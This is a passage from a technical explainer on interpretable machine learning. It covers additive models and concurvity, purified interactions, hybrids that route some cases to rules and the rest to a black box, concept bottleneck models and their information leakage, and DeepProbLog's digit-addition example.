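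The graphs also showed problems that the old rules had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients, perhaps because people with these conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana added heart disease to the list and said he believed the 1990s network had learned these patterns without anyone noticing. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data had no values in that range. The records used 0 for any heart rate that was normal or missing.

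Whether the asthma curve is wrong depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the usual care. But it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The repaired value cannot be estimated from the data because most of the asthmatics had received intensive care, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide where the curve should go.

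Someone also has to look at the curve. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues sorted them by how much each added to one patient's score instead of trying to present them all. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from having had 40 hospital stays in total and 19 in the past year. Sorting the terms makes a single prediction easy to follow, but a mistake like the asthma one could go unnoticed among thousands of graphs.

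### One prediction, several sets of curves

Deleting the asthma curve removes what the model has learned about asthma only if no other curve has learned part of it. This is not guaranteed when facts overlap. Suppose the lender sends one reminder letter for each late payment and records both. The applicant then has three late payments and three letters, and only the sum of the two contributions affects the score:

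| Late payments | Reminder letters | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The curves can differ in this way without changing the prediction for any applicant. Yet in the last row, reminder letters would appear to lower the risk. If the lender deleted the late-payments curve from the model in the middle row, half of the effect of late payments would remain.

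Statisticians call it "concurvity" when a combination of other curves in a model can imitate one of its curves, even imperfectly. In the housing data that *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) examines, the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so the data determine the sum of their two curves well, but not either curve alone.

EBMs deal with this by splitting a shared signal evenly. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, using a million artificial records in which one fact was a copy of another. Each fact's curve got half the signal. Because an even split can make every fact in a large group look unimportant, they measure the importance of the group as a whole. They add up the group's contributions for each person, then average the absolute values of these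 totals.

In a study of 1,396 visits by 521 adolescents, an additive model predicted a measure of depressive symptoms. The most important single feature was emotional stability, but the most important group was life events and trauma, although only five of its features were among the top 20. In a study of 105,336 hip-replacement patients, features of the patient's community were together about eight times as important as race for predicting death within 90 days. Ranking the features' curves one at a time would have underestimated the importance of both groups.

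Keeping only one of the overlapping facts doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues generated data in which three facts directly determined the outcome, then replaced one of the three with a fact that affected the outcome only indirectly. The average error of a neural additive model rose from 0.528 to 0.539, but results varied by about 0.01 between runs, so it would be hard to tell from accuracy alone which model had the right facts.

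Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty, proposed by Julien Siems and colleagues in 2023, on curves whose contributions are correlated. When one fact is a copy of another, the penalty makes the model use only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. In a harder example, the penalty reduced the correlation, but the contributions still depended on each other nonlinearly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts should see several almost equally good models rather than a single one, an approach based on the Rashomon set.

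### Purifying the interactions

Pairwise terms cause trouble even when the facts are unrelated, because a table for two facts can also contain the effect of each fact alone. Suppose a model has flat curves for late payments and high debts, and a table that adds 1.0 for applicants who have both. It looks as if neither fact matters on its own. But if half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the other, the same predictions can come from these terms:

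- a constant of 0.25
- late payments: +0.25 if yes, −0.25 if no
- high debts: +0.25 if yes, −0.25 if no
- the pair: +0.25 if the applicant has both or neither, −0.25 if only one

An applicant with both problems gets 0.25 four times, which makes 1.0, and for everybody else the terms cancel to zero.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, prefer this version because they count as an interaction only what the single curves cannot explain. Their purification algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row of the table and adds it to the curve for the corresponding fact, then does the same with the columns. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero, and moves the curves' averages into the constant. The predictions stay the same, but the graphs can change a lot. In one model of California house prices, the original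 table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the error. EBM training now includes purification, according to Bosschieter and colleagues.

Purification gives a unique answer only once the modeller has chosen a population to average over. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes two options, a simple average over the cells of the table or an average weighted by how many people fall into each cell. If most applicants with late payments also have high debts, the two averages give different curves. Lengerich and colleagues found that this choice considerably changed the strength of the single-fact effects in models trained on the COMPAS data. A lender who tells an applicant that late payments added 1.2 to the score should also be able to say which population that figure is based on.

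Correlated facts make pure interactions harder to define as well as to estimate. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) explains that the usual formula, which uses averages of the outcome for given values of the facts, no longer isolates pure interactions. According to *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026), the data may not even determine whether an effect involves two facts or three. The model's answer is then arbitrary, and may change if training starts from different random numbers. Repeating the training can expose an unstable interaction, but a stable result may reflect only a convention, such as the even split in an EBM.

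## Sending some cases to a readable model and the rest to a black box

A rule list or an additive model used alone has to make a prediction for every applicant, including those for whom it predicts poorly. In a gated hybrid, a gate sends inputs from one region to a readable model and all others to a black box. The transparency rate is the share of cases that fall inside that region. It is 0 for a black box alone and 1 for a fully readable model.

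If the readable part consists of rules, the rules can also serve as the gate. A lender might use this hybrid:

- If the applicant has three or more late payments and debts above 40% of income, refuse.
- Otherwise, if the applicant has no late payments and debts below 30% of income, approve.
- Otherwise, use the neural network's answer.

The first rule determines the outcome for the loan applicant from the earlier sections. An applicant with one late payment gets the network's answer, and the lender can explain only why neither rule applied.

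### What one point of accuracy buys

Suppose the lender tests this hybrid on 1,000 past applicants. The rules handle 600 cases and get 540 right, while the network handles 400 and gets 320 right. The hybrid is therefore right in 860 cases, or 86%. The network alone would be right in 870, or 87%, so explaining 60% of the decisions lowers accuracy by one percentage point. All of the loss comes from the 600 cases handled by the rules, where the network would have got 550 right.

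To find such a hybrid, a designer adds a third term to the objective for rule lists:

error + λ × number of rules + β × share of cases sent to the black box

The weight β (beta) sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for transparency. With λ at 0.005 and β at 0.1, the hybrid totals 0.14 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.19 and the network alone totals 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.23, so the search selects the hybrid. With β at 0.02, the hybrid totals 0.158 and the network alone totals 0.150, so the search selects the network. The lender can try many values of β, plot accuracy against the transparency rate, and choose a point on the curve.

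### Fitting rules around a finished black box

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) proposed the transparency rate as a measure and introduced Hybrid Rule Sets, which are designed to raise it. A Hybrid Rule Set has one set of rules for "yes" and another for "no". A case that fits any "yes" rule gets a yes, a case that fits only "no" rules gets a no, and a case that fits no rule goes to the black box. The black box is already trained and doesn't change, and the search for rules needs nothing from it except its answers on the training records.

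Wang uses a random search that starts with the black box alone and changes one rule at a time. About a third of the steps remove a rule to shorten the model, and another third add a rule to cover more cases. The remaining steps pick a case that the current hybrid gets wrong and change the rules to correct it. The search sometimes accepts a worse model so that it doesn't get stuck, but does this less often as it goes on.

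On five public data sets, Wang measured how many cases the rules could take over without making the hybrid less accurate than its black box. The ranges in the table cover three kinds of black box, except for the reviews, where Wang used one neural network.

| Prediction | Accuracy of black box | Transparency rate at no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of violence on young people | 90–91% | 61–82% |
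| Credit card default | 82% | 89–91% |
| Reoffending after prison | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10–26% |
| Whether a Yelp review is positive | 76% | 43% |

None of these hybrids had more than five rules. The readmission results show that even a weak black box can be hard to replace, since the rules could take over at most about a quarter of its cases.

A hybrid with a high transparency rate can also leave one kind of prediction entirely unexplained. One hybrid for the data on young people had a single rule, which predicted "no" for 78% of them based on three questions about violence and crime among their family and friends. It had no rule for "yes", so every "yes" came from the black box. If a lender's hybrid predicted defaults this way, the lender could explain most of its approvals but none of its refusals.

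Wang also tried the method on 51,228 appeals for donations towards medical bills, predicting which would raise less than a tenth of their target. A neural network that used a week of daily data was right 96% of the time. A hybrid with seven rules had a transparency rate of 82%, but its accuracy fell to 77%. If the network was still right on 96% of the cases left to it, the rules were right on only about 73% of theirs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rules, which used only facts available on the day of the appeal and so could be used to warn people a week earlier. One rule predicts failure for any appeal launched in June, and the company can read it and ask whether that pattern is likely to last.

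Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, extended the approach to other readable models, including a weighted sum of the inputs. They consider it an advantage that the designer never has to see inside the black box, because its owner can keep the technique secret. This makes hybrids easier to build but doesn't help the people whose cases go to the black box.

### One list, several transparency rates

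A year after Hybrid Rule Sets, Danqing Pan, Tong Wang and Satoshi Hara introduced Companion Rule Lists, which offer several transparency rates from one run of training. The rules are ordered, and the black box can handle the cases that remain after any rule. A list of three rules therefore contains three hybrids, which apply the first rule, the first two, or all three before using the black box. Each extra rule raises the transparency rate. Training maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against transparency, with a penalty for length, so it favours short lists that stay accurate as the rules decide more cases.

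Both methods depend on random search, which makes the transparency rate hard to control. In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Julien Ferry, Gabriel Laberge and Ulrich Aïvodji repeated the training with different random numbers. In half of the runs, a user who wanted Companion Rule Lists to explain at least half of the COMPAS cases would have had to accept a rate of about 75%, possibly losing more accuracy than necessary. With Hybrid Rule Sets, the rate on one income data set jumped from 0 to about 50% at a certain value of β.

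### Training the black box first or last

HybridCORELS, from the same work, lets the user set a minimum transparency rate. It searches rule lists as CORELS does, but accepts a list as the new best only if its rules cover enough of the training records to meet that minimum. β is small enough that it only breaks ties between lists that are equally short and accurate.

One version trains the black box first. Its errors on the training cases are then known, so the search can look for rules that correct them. This order suits a lender that already has a neural network and wants to explain some of its decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting certificate of optimality as covering the readable component. The certificate proves that no other rule list would work better with this black box, but another black box might make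 a better hybrid.

The other version trains the black box last. Since the black box doesn't exist yet, the search assumes it will get every remaining case right, except where records have identical facts but different outcomes. Under this assumption, adding a rule cannot reduce the error, so the search lengthens the list only to reach the required transparency rate. This version then trains the black box to specialise in the cases the rules don't cover.

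Training the black box only on the cases the rules don't cover could leave it with too few examples. Ferry and colleagues instead train it on all the cases, giving each uncovered case a weight of e^α and each covered case a weight of 1. A mistake on an uncovered case therefore counts 2.72 times as much as a mistake on a covered one when α is 1, and 7.39 times as much when α is 2. These two values improved the black box most often, by up to 2.27 percentage points on the uncovered cases. Stronger weighting sometimes made it worse when the rules covered nearly everything and left few cases to learn from.

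Training both parts together could in principle work better than training one before the other, since each could adapt to the other. Ferry and colleagues left this as an open problem because it requires a single training procedure for two very different kinds of model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: An Overview on Hybrid Models*, Quesada, del Jesus and González (2024) knew of no attempt to do this and found that most hybrids still trained the black box first.

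### How the methods compare

Ferry and colleagues tested all four methods on 6,150 COMPAS records, 48,842 people in an American income data set and 203,358 Texans whose employment status the models had to predict. All four methods chose from the same candidate rules. On the income and employment data, HybridCORELS could explain about 70% of cases while staying as accurate as the black box alone.

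The following hybrids for the employment data all used AdaBoost, a form of boosting, as their black box:

| Method | Rules | Transparency rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule List | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, black box last | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

These are the most accurate examples from one split of the data, so the small differences between the last three mean little. The clearer advantage of HybridCORELS is that its transparency rate on new cases stayed very close to the rate the user had set.

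On the COMPAS records, a hybrid with three rules in front of a random forest was right in 68.1% of cases, more than the forest alone, and explained 42.7% of all cases. Ferry and colleagues repeatedly found such an improvement in accuracy on these records when they trained the black box last.

### Why a hybrid might beat its black box

A complex model can fit chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in new cases. If a few rules handle the easy cases, the hybrid is less able to fit such patterns. Ferry and colleagues analyse this idea with a generalisation bound, a formula that gives an upper limit on the probability that a trained model will do badly on new cases.

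Let C be the transparency rate, M the number of training records, K the number of possible complex models and S the much smaller number of possible readable ones. If the right region is known in advance, the probability that the hybrid's error on new cases exceeds ε is at most:

(1 − K)·C^M + (1 − S)·(1 − C)^M + K·((1 − C)·e^(−ε) + C)^M + S·(C·e^(−ε) + 1 − C)^M

The first two terms cover the unlikely event that all the records fall on the same side of the gate. The third covers the risk that a bad complex model fits the training records by luck, and the fourth covers the same risk for a readable model. Each record can expose a bad model only on the side where the record falls. With ε at 0.1 and a transparency rate of 0.6, each additional record reduces the multiplier of K to 0.962 of its previous value and the multiplier of S to 0.943. At a rate of 0.9 the figures are 0.990 and 0.914, so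 the records expose bad complex models much more slowly.

The best share of cases to send to the readable model lies between none and all. It falls as the number of possible complex models grows, because choosing among them takes more data, and rises with the number of records, because a smaller share of them is then enough to train the black box.

Ferry and colleagues warn against using the formula to choose a rate in practice. It assumes that some hybrid makes no errors, which is far from true on the COMPAS data. The bound is also loose, so the actual risk may be much lower and the best rate may differ from the one the formula gives. At rates of 0 and 1 the formula gives a value above 1, which puts no limit on a probability. Because a black box alone has a rate of 0, the formula can rank hybrids with different rates but cannot show that any of them beats the black box. The evidence for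 that comes from experiments such as the one on COMPAS.

### The cases left to the black box

In the lender's example, the rules are right for 90% of the applicants they handle, while the network is right for only 80% of the ones it handles. The applicants who get no explanation are also more likely to be judged wrongly, and they may most need a reason they can challenge.

Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, report that a black box's error rate on its share of new cases can be more than ten times the readable model's error rate on the rest. This is only partly because the black box gets harder cases. It may also look nearly perfect on some training records because it has overfitted them. The search then tends to send similar cases to it, but the apparent advantage disappears on new cases.

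Their alternative uses a sequence of small decision trees. Each leaf either gives an answer or passes the case to the next tree, and only cases that no tree has decided go to the black box. Between stages, the method retrains the black box with full weight on the remaining cases and less weight on cases unlike them. The black box can then specialise in the remaining cases while still learning from the others.

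Heile and colleagues compared these hybrids with XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, and let at most a quarter of cases reach the black box. On California housing data, a single tree was right in 88.9% of cases, while the sequence and XGBoost were both right in about 91.0%. On a harder data set, the sequence was right in 79.7% of cases and XGBoost in 82.8%. When about 40% of cases could go to the black box, the sequence came within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 data sets. Hybrid Rule Sets and HybridCORELS had to send most cases to the black box to come that close.

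*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) also extends hybrids to trees, and points out that people can see why a case went to the black box, because the readable part routes each case. An applicant could learn, for example, that their case went to the black box because of a single late payment, but not why the black box gave the answer it did.

*Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) reverses the gate, so the black box decides when its confidence is above 0.6 and rules decide the remaining cases. This gives explanations to the people the black box is least certain about. But on a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the rules decide only when the black box's confidence is between 0.5 and 0.6. Because the gate depends on that confidence, nobody can read the gate to find out in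 advance who will get an explanation.

### Who gets a readable decision

The three rules in the COMPAS hybrid apply only to people aged 24 or over, so the random forest makes every prediction for younger defendants. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) checks systematically for such differences by age, gender and race. It calculates the transparency rate for each group and subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. For example, if rules decided 80% of men's cases and 50% of women's, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

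They tested Hybrid Rule Sets, Companion Rule Lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on COMPAS, income and employment data. For each setting they trained one model on the original records and 1,000 more on random resamples, then compared models of nearly equal accuracy. In several cases the rules decided almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another, a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. Gaps were usually largest when the overall transparency rate was between 25% and 75%, where the rules and the black box each decide a substantial share of cases. With Hybrid Rule Sets on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally got readable decisions less often than other groups.

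To reduce these gaps, Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed HybridCORELS to reject any list whose gap on the training records exceeded five points. On COMPAS, the gaps on new cases shrank considerably, while accuracy barely changed and the lists grew only slightly. The limit sometimes made the predictions fairer too. In the hybrids with the highest transparency rates whose black box was trained first, tightening the limit for gender from 25 points to five reduced the difference between men and women in the share of actual reoffenders flagged, from about 25 points to 18.

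Equal rates across groups don't guarantee that similar models will treat a particular person the same way. Jabbar Zare and colleagues also counted how often each person got a readable decision across the similarly accurate models. They gave each person an arbitrariness score, which was 0 if all the models treated the person the same way and 1 if half used the rules and half the black box. A person whose case the rules decided in 90% of models would score 0.2. Scores were highest at intermediate transparency rates, and limiting the gaps between groups barely changed them. A defendant could therefore get a readable decision from one hybrid and an unexplained one from another that was about as accurate and differed only in the resampled records and random numbers used in training.

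## Deciding through named concepts and logical rules

A concept bottleneck model explains the last step of every decision, whereas a gated hybrid explains some decisions completely and others not at all. In a bird classifier, for example, an opaque network estimates from a picture whether each concept on a fixed list applies, such as "wing is black" or "beak is hooked". A simpler model then chooses the species from those estimates alone.

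The bottleneck is the restriction that the picture can affect the answer only through the concepts. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) state this as the formal condition that, once the concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the answer. This makes the last step, from concepts to answer, much easier to check. A complete table of a model's answers would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows (about 10³⁰) for pictures of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, but only 1,024 rows for ten yes-or-no concepts.

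### Training the two parts

Researchers were already using such models for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to the idea with a simple recipe. They take an ordinary image network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty for wrong concepts. Each training picture needs labels for its concepts as well as the correct answer. The objective becomes:

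task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures how wrong the answers are, and the concept loss adds up how far each concept estimate is from its label. When λ, the weight on the concept loss, is close to zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the labeled concepts.

Joint training minimises this sum, adjusting both parts at once. Sequential training trains the concept network first, then trains the final model on its estimates. Independent training also trains the parts separately, but it trains the final model on the true concept labels, so that model receives the network's estimates only after training.

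These differences affect what the final model can learn. Suppose the network often labels dark brown wings as black. A sequentially trained final model can learn to give "wing is black" less weight, while an independently trained one is trained only on correct labels and will give the estimate too much weight. Joint training can also change the concept itself by moving the estimates away from their labels wherever that improves the answer.

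### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 attributes. The attribute labels came from individual crowdworkers and were unreliable, so the researchers replaced them with a majority vote for each species. For example, if crowdworkers labeled more than half of the crows as having black wings, the researchers gave every crow that label.

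| Training | Knees: error in grade | Knees: concept error | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight. The concept errors for knees are in standard deviations. An ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from simple models the researchers fitted to its inner layers afterwards. Those errors are much higher, which suggests that it's better to train a network on the concepts than to look for them later.

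The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and a sequentially trained model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points, depending on the training. The knee X-ray result is a limited success for readability because the final model was a small three-layer neural network, whereas the bird models ended in a weighted sum that a person could read.

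Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the knee result, based on a simplified case where every relationship is linear. Let d be the number of inputs, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the amount of noise in the concepts and in the answer. With plenty of data, the bottleneck's error above the unavoidable minimum, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most:

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

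With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, and ten times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, this comes to 0.1. A few clean concepts can therefore make learning easier, but most of that advantage disappears when the concepts are noisy.

Concepts can also protect against misleading backgrounds. The researchers pasted birds of each species onto that species' own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the network less likely to associate it with any one of them.

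### Correcting a concept

A person who sees that a concept's estimated value is wrong can replace it, and the final model then recalculates the answer. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. For example, a radiologist might recognise that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and set that concept to zero. On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten estimates with the radiologists' values reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

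Independent training benefited most when all the concepts were corrected, because its final model had learned from correct values. With joint training on the X-rays at λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse. The final model had learned to use numbers that no longer meant what their names suggested. A weighted sum is the version of the final model that people can read, but using it instead of the three-layer version also made corrections less effective, for reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain.

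Corrections also improved the bird models considerably, but under favorable conditions. The "correct" value of each attribute was the majority value for the bird's species, so every correction revealed a little about which species it was. A birdwatcher would have to judge from the bird in the photograph alone, and might get the attribute wrong.

### How 0.71 and 0.74 can encode a species

American crows and fish crows both have black wings. Suppose a network estimates "wing is black" at 0.71 for every American crow and 0.74 for every fish crow. A reader would take both numbers to mean that the wing is probably black. But the final model could use this formula:

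score for fish crow = 200 × value − 145

The score is −3 for the American crow and +3 for the fish crow. The formula from the additive loan model turns these scores into probabilities of 5% and 95% that the bird is a fish crow. The model has identified the species almost perfectly from a concept that is identical in both. This is leakage, where the value contains information about the answer that doesn't belong to the concept's meaning.

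Joint training can encourage this leakage because it can lower the total loss. A common concept loss for a true concept is −ln(value), which is zero at a value of 1 and averages about 0.32 for the two crows. With λ at 0.01, the setting Koh and colleagues used for birds, leaking adds 0.003 to the total loss, while the same kind of loss for the species falls from 0.69, for a guess between the two crows, to 0.05. With λ at 10, these particular values would raise the total loss, but 0.97 and 0.99 could carry the same information and add only about 0.2, provided the final model used larger weights.

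Leakage can also make a correction harmful. Suppose a birdwatcher raises the model's "black wing" value for an American crow from 0.71 to 1, because the wing really is black. The score then jumps to 55, and the model becomes virtually certain that the bird is a fish crow.

### Experiments that exposed the leak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the knee models with only one concept at a time. A single clinical sign is a weak predictor of arthritis grade, so accuracy should have fallen sharply. With the last of the ten concepts, a model that used the radiologists' true values had an error of 0.80. The independently trained bottleneck had an error of 0.79 and the sequential one 0.75, but the jointly trained one had an error of only 0.44, almost as good as its result with all ten concepts. The jointly trained model's value for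 that concept must therefore contain information beyond the concept itself.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used post-hoc methods to see which pixels affected each bird concept. The prediction for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. They warn that these methods may not suit bottlenecks, but the training labels offer a plausible explanation for the result. Every bird of a species had the same wing label, so a network that recognised the species by its head could predict that label correctly without using the wing pixels.

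Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage in sequential training too, where the concept network is trained without the final task. They used handwritten digits, with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every picture, so a model using them to tell odd digits from even ones should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The concept network's estimates were never exactly zero, because they depended on how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and this resemblance helped to separate odd digits from even ones.

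A missing concept makes the problem worse. In an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues made the answer depend on three independent facts but gave the bottleneck only two of them. Those two facts alone allowed an AUC (the ranking measure from the pneumonia study) of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so it had passed on the third fact through the outputs meant for the other two. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing fact did not reliably help, because in some runs the unit encoded other information.

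### Measuring and reducing leakage

One remedy is to round every estimate to yes or no. Both crows then have a value of 1, and the final model can't distinguish them. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by randomly dividing the data, captured a surprising amount of information when there were enough of them. They also tried removing the correlation between concepts, but could still predict each concept from the others' representations. This is possible because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other in more complicated ways.

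Independent training doesn't reward leakage, because the final model learns from clean labels. On the bird data, independent training made the model four percentage points less accurate than joint training did. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because joint training can also adapt the final model to imperfect estimates.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposed two scores based on information theory. The first, concepts-task leakage, compares how much an estimate reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which applies the scores to models with more than one type of input, writes it as:

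leakage = max(0, (I(estimate; answer) − I(true concept; answer)) / H(answer))

Here I is the information that two quantities share, and H is the information needed to specify the answer. If the two crows are equally common, specifying the species takes one bit. The score is 1 because the estimate provides that whole bit, while the true wing colour provides none of it. The second score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

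Other measures assess what the estimates add to what is already known. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats the true concepts as known, while *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the rounded values. The choice matters if the network gets a concept wrong, because the rounded value then contains the mistake too.

### Vectors in place of single numbers

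If two concepts are not enough to determine the answer, a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept more room. For "wing is black", their network produces two lists of numbers, or vectors, one for the case where the concept is true and one for the case where it is false. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is true, and passes on a mixture:

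vector for the concept = p × true vector + (1 − p) × false vector

A person who knows that the wing is black can set p to 1, which selects the true vector. To make the final model respond to such corrections, the training procedure randomly sets p to its correct value, in a quarter of cases in the experiments.

The gain was largest where the concepts were incomplete. In a task with photographs of celebrities, the embedding model had six concepts to distinguish 256 classes, and it was about five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network trained without concepts. On an artificial task, it was up to 45 points more accurate than bottlenecks that represent each concept with a single number. Corrections also worked well, and a few wrong ones did little damage.

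The drawback is that people can't follow the model's final step. In one test on birds, with 28 concepts and a vector of 16 numbers for each, the final model received 448 numbers, while the explanation showed only 28 probabilities. Two photographs could have identical probabilities and still get different answers, because the vectors are computed separately for each photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the vectors for "has white wings" separated into white-winged birds and others, then formed smaller clusters by species within each group. They regard these clusters as meaningful structure, but the clusters also show that a vector named after wing colour contains information about species. That may be why a few wrong corrections did so little damage.

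### Whether leakage is worth having

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete and people don't want to give up much accuracy, so information outside the concepts has to reach the answer. In this view, leakage is "benign" if it preserves the missing information but keeps it separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes.

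To encourage this, training adds a third loss, the error in the answer when all the concepts are set to their correct values. In a test with only 22 bird concepts, a model trained this way with 500 extra unnamed units in its bottleneck was right in 73.3% of cases, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra units. The model with the extra units estimated the concepts about as well, and correcting its estimates improved its answers.

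Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models relied on the same concepts, by comparing the five with the largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as between two runs of the ordinary bottleneck. Without the third loss, only 2.0 were the same.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The case that leaky models remain readable is weaker. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck's predictions can't be fully explained either. But if its final step is readable, people can fully trace how it got from the concepts to its answer, even if the answer is wrong. The leaky model gets about 26 more birds in every hundred right by using unnamed information, and nobody can tell from its concepts which birds those are or why it got them right. A birdwatcher may accept that in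 return for the accuracy, but a loan applicant who wants to challenge a refusal would get a list of concepts that might not include the deciding factor.

### Concepts supplied by another model

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive. The bird collection came with 312 attributes for each photograph, or about 3.7 million labels. Label-free bottlenecks replace hand labels with the output of other AI systems. In a common design, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues used in 2023, a language model lists visual features of each class, such as "a hooked beak". A vision-language model, trained on pictures with captions, scores how well each phrase matches each picture. The bottleneck learns to reproduce these scores, and a weighted sum turns them into an answer. Designers have since added concept layers to large language models too.

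According to Espinosa Zarlenga, such models still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that the phrases leave out useful information. The approach also requires that people can put the concepts into words and that a vision-language model can recognise them. A general model may recognise a hooked beak but not a rare sign on a specialised scan.

Concepts are harder to check when nobody has labelled them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and describes a test for this that needs true labels. The test ranks the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the answer, then compares how well the estimated and true values of the least relevant ones predict it. If the estimates predict it better, they contain information beyond the concepts themselves. The test repeats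 this comparison while adding concepts one by one, and averages the differences.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the concepts-task score for four designs that learned from discovered concepts rather than given ones. A plain bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a version that represents concepts as probability distributions 0.108. These figures come from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but they fit the expectation that richer representations leak more. A design that predicts the answer directly from the image had the lowest score, 0.002. Its concepts barely leak because its answer doesn't depend on them, so a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful.

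Mahinpei and colleagues found that leakage grew as they added random, meaningless concepts. Long lists of phrases therefore call for particular caution. A label-free bottleneck with thousands of phrases could be accurate even if many of the phrases had little to do with what their scores measured.

### Adding digits that nobody has labelled

When people already know how the concepts determine the answer, they can write the final step themselves as a logical rule, and this rule can replace the concept labels during training. DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, connects neural networks to ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with uncertain facts.

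Its best-known task shows two handwritten digits and asks for their sum. Each training example has two pictures and a label such as 8, but nothing identifies the digits. The network reads one picture at a time and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The program contains the rule of addition, and calculates the probability of a sum s from every pair of digits that produces it:

P(sum = s) = Σ P(first digit = a) × P(second digit = b), over all pairs with a + b = s

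Suppose the pictures show 3 and 5. Early in training, the network gives the first picture a 70% chance of being a 3 and 30% of being an 8. It gives the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and 20% of being a 0. Two pairs with a total of 8 are possible:

- 3 + 5, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56
- 8 + 0, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

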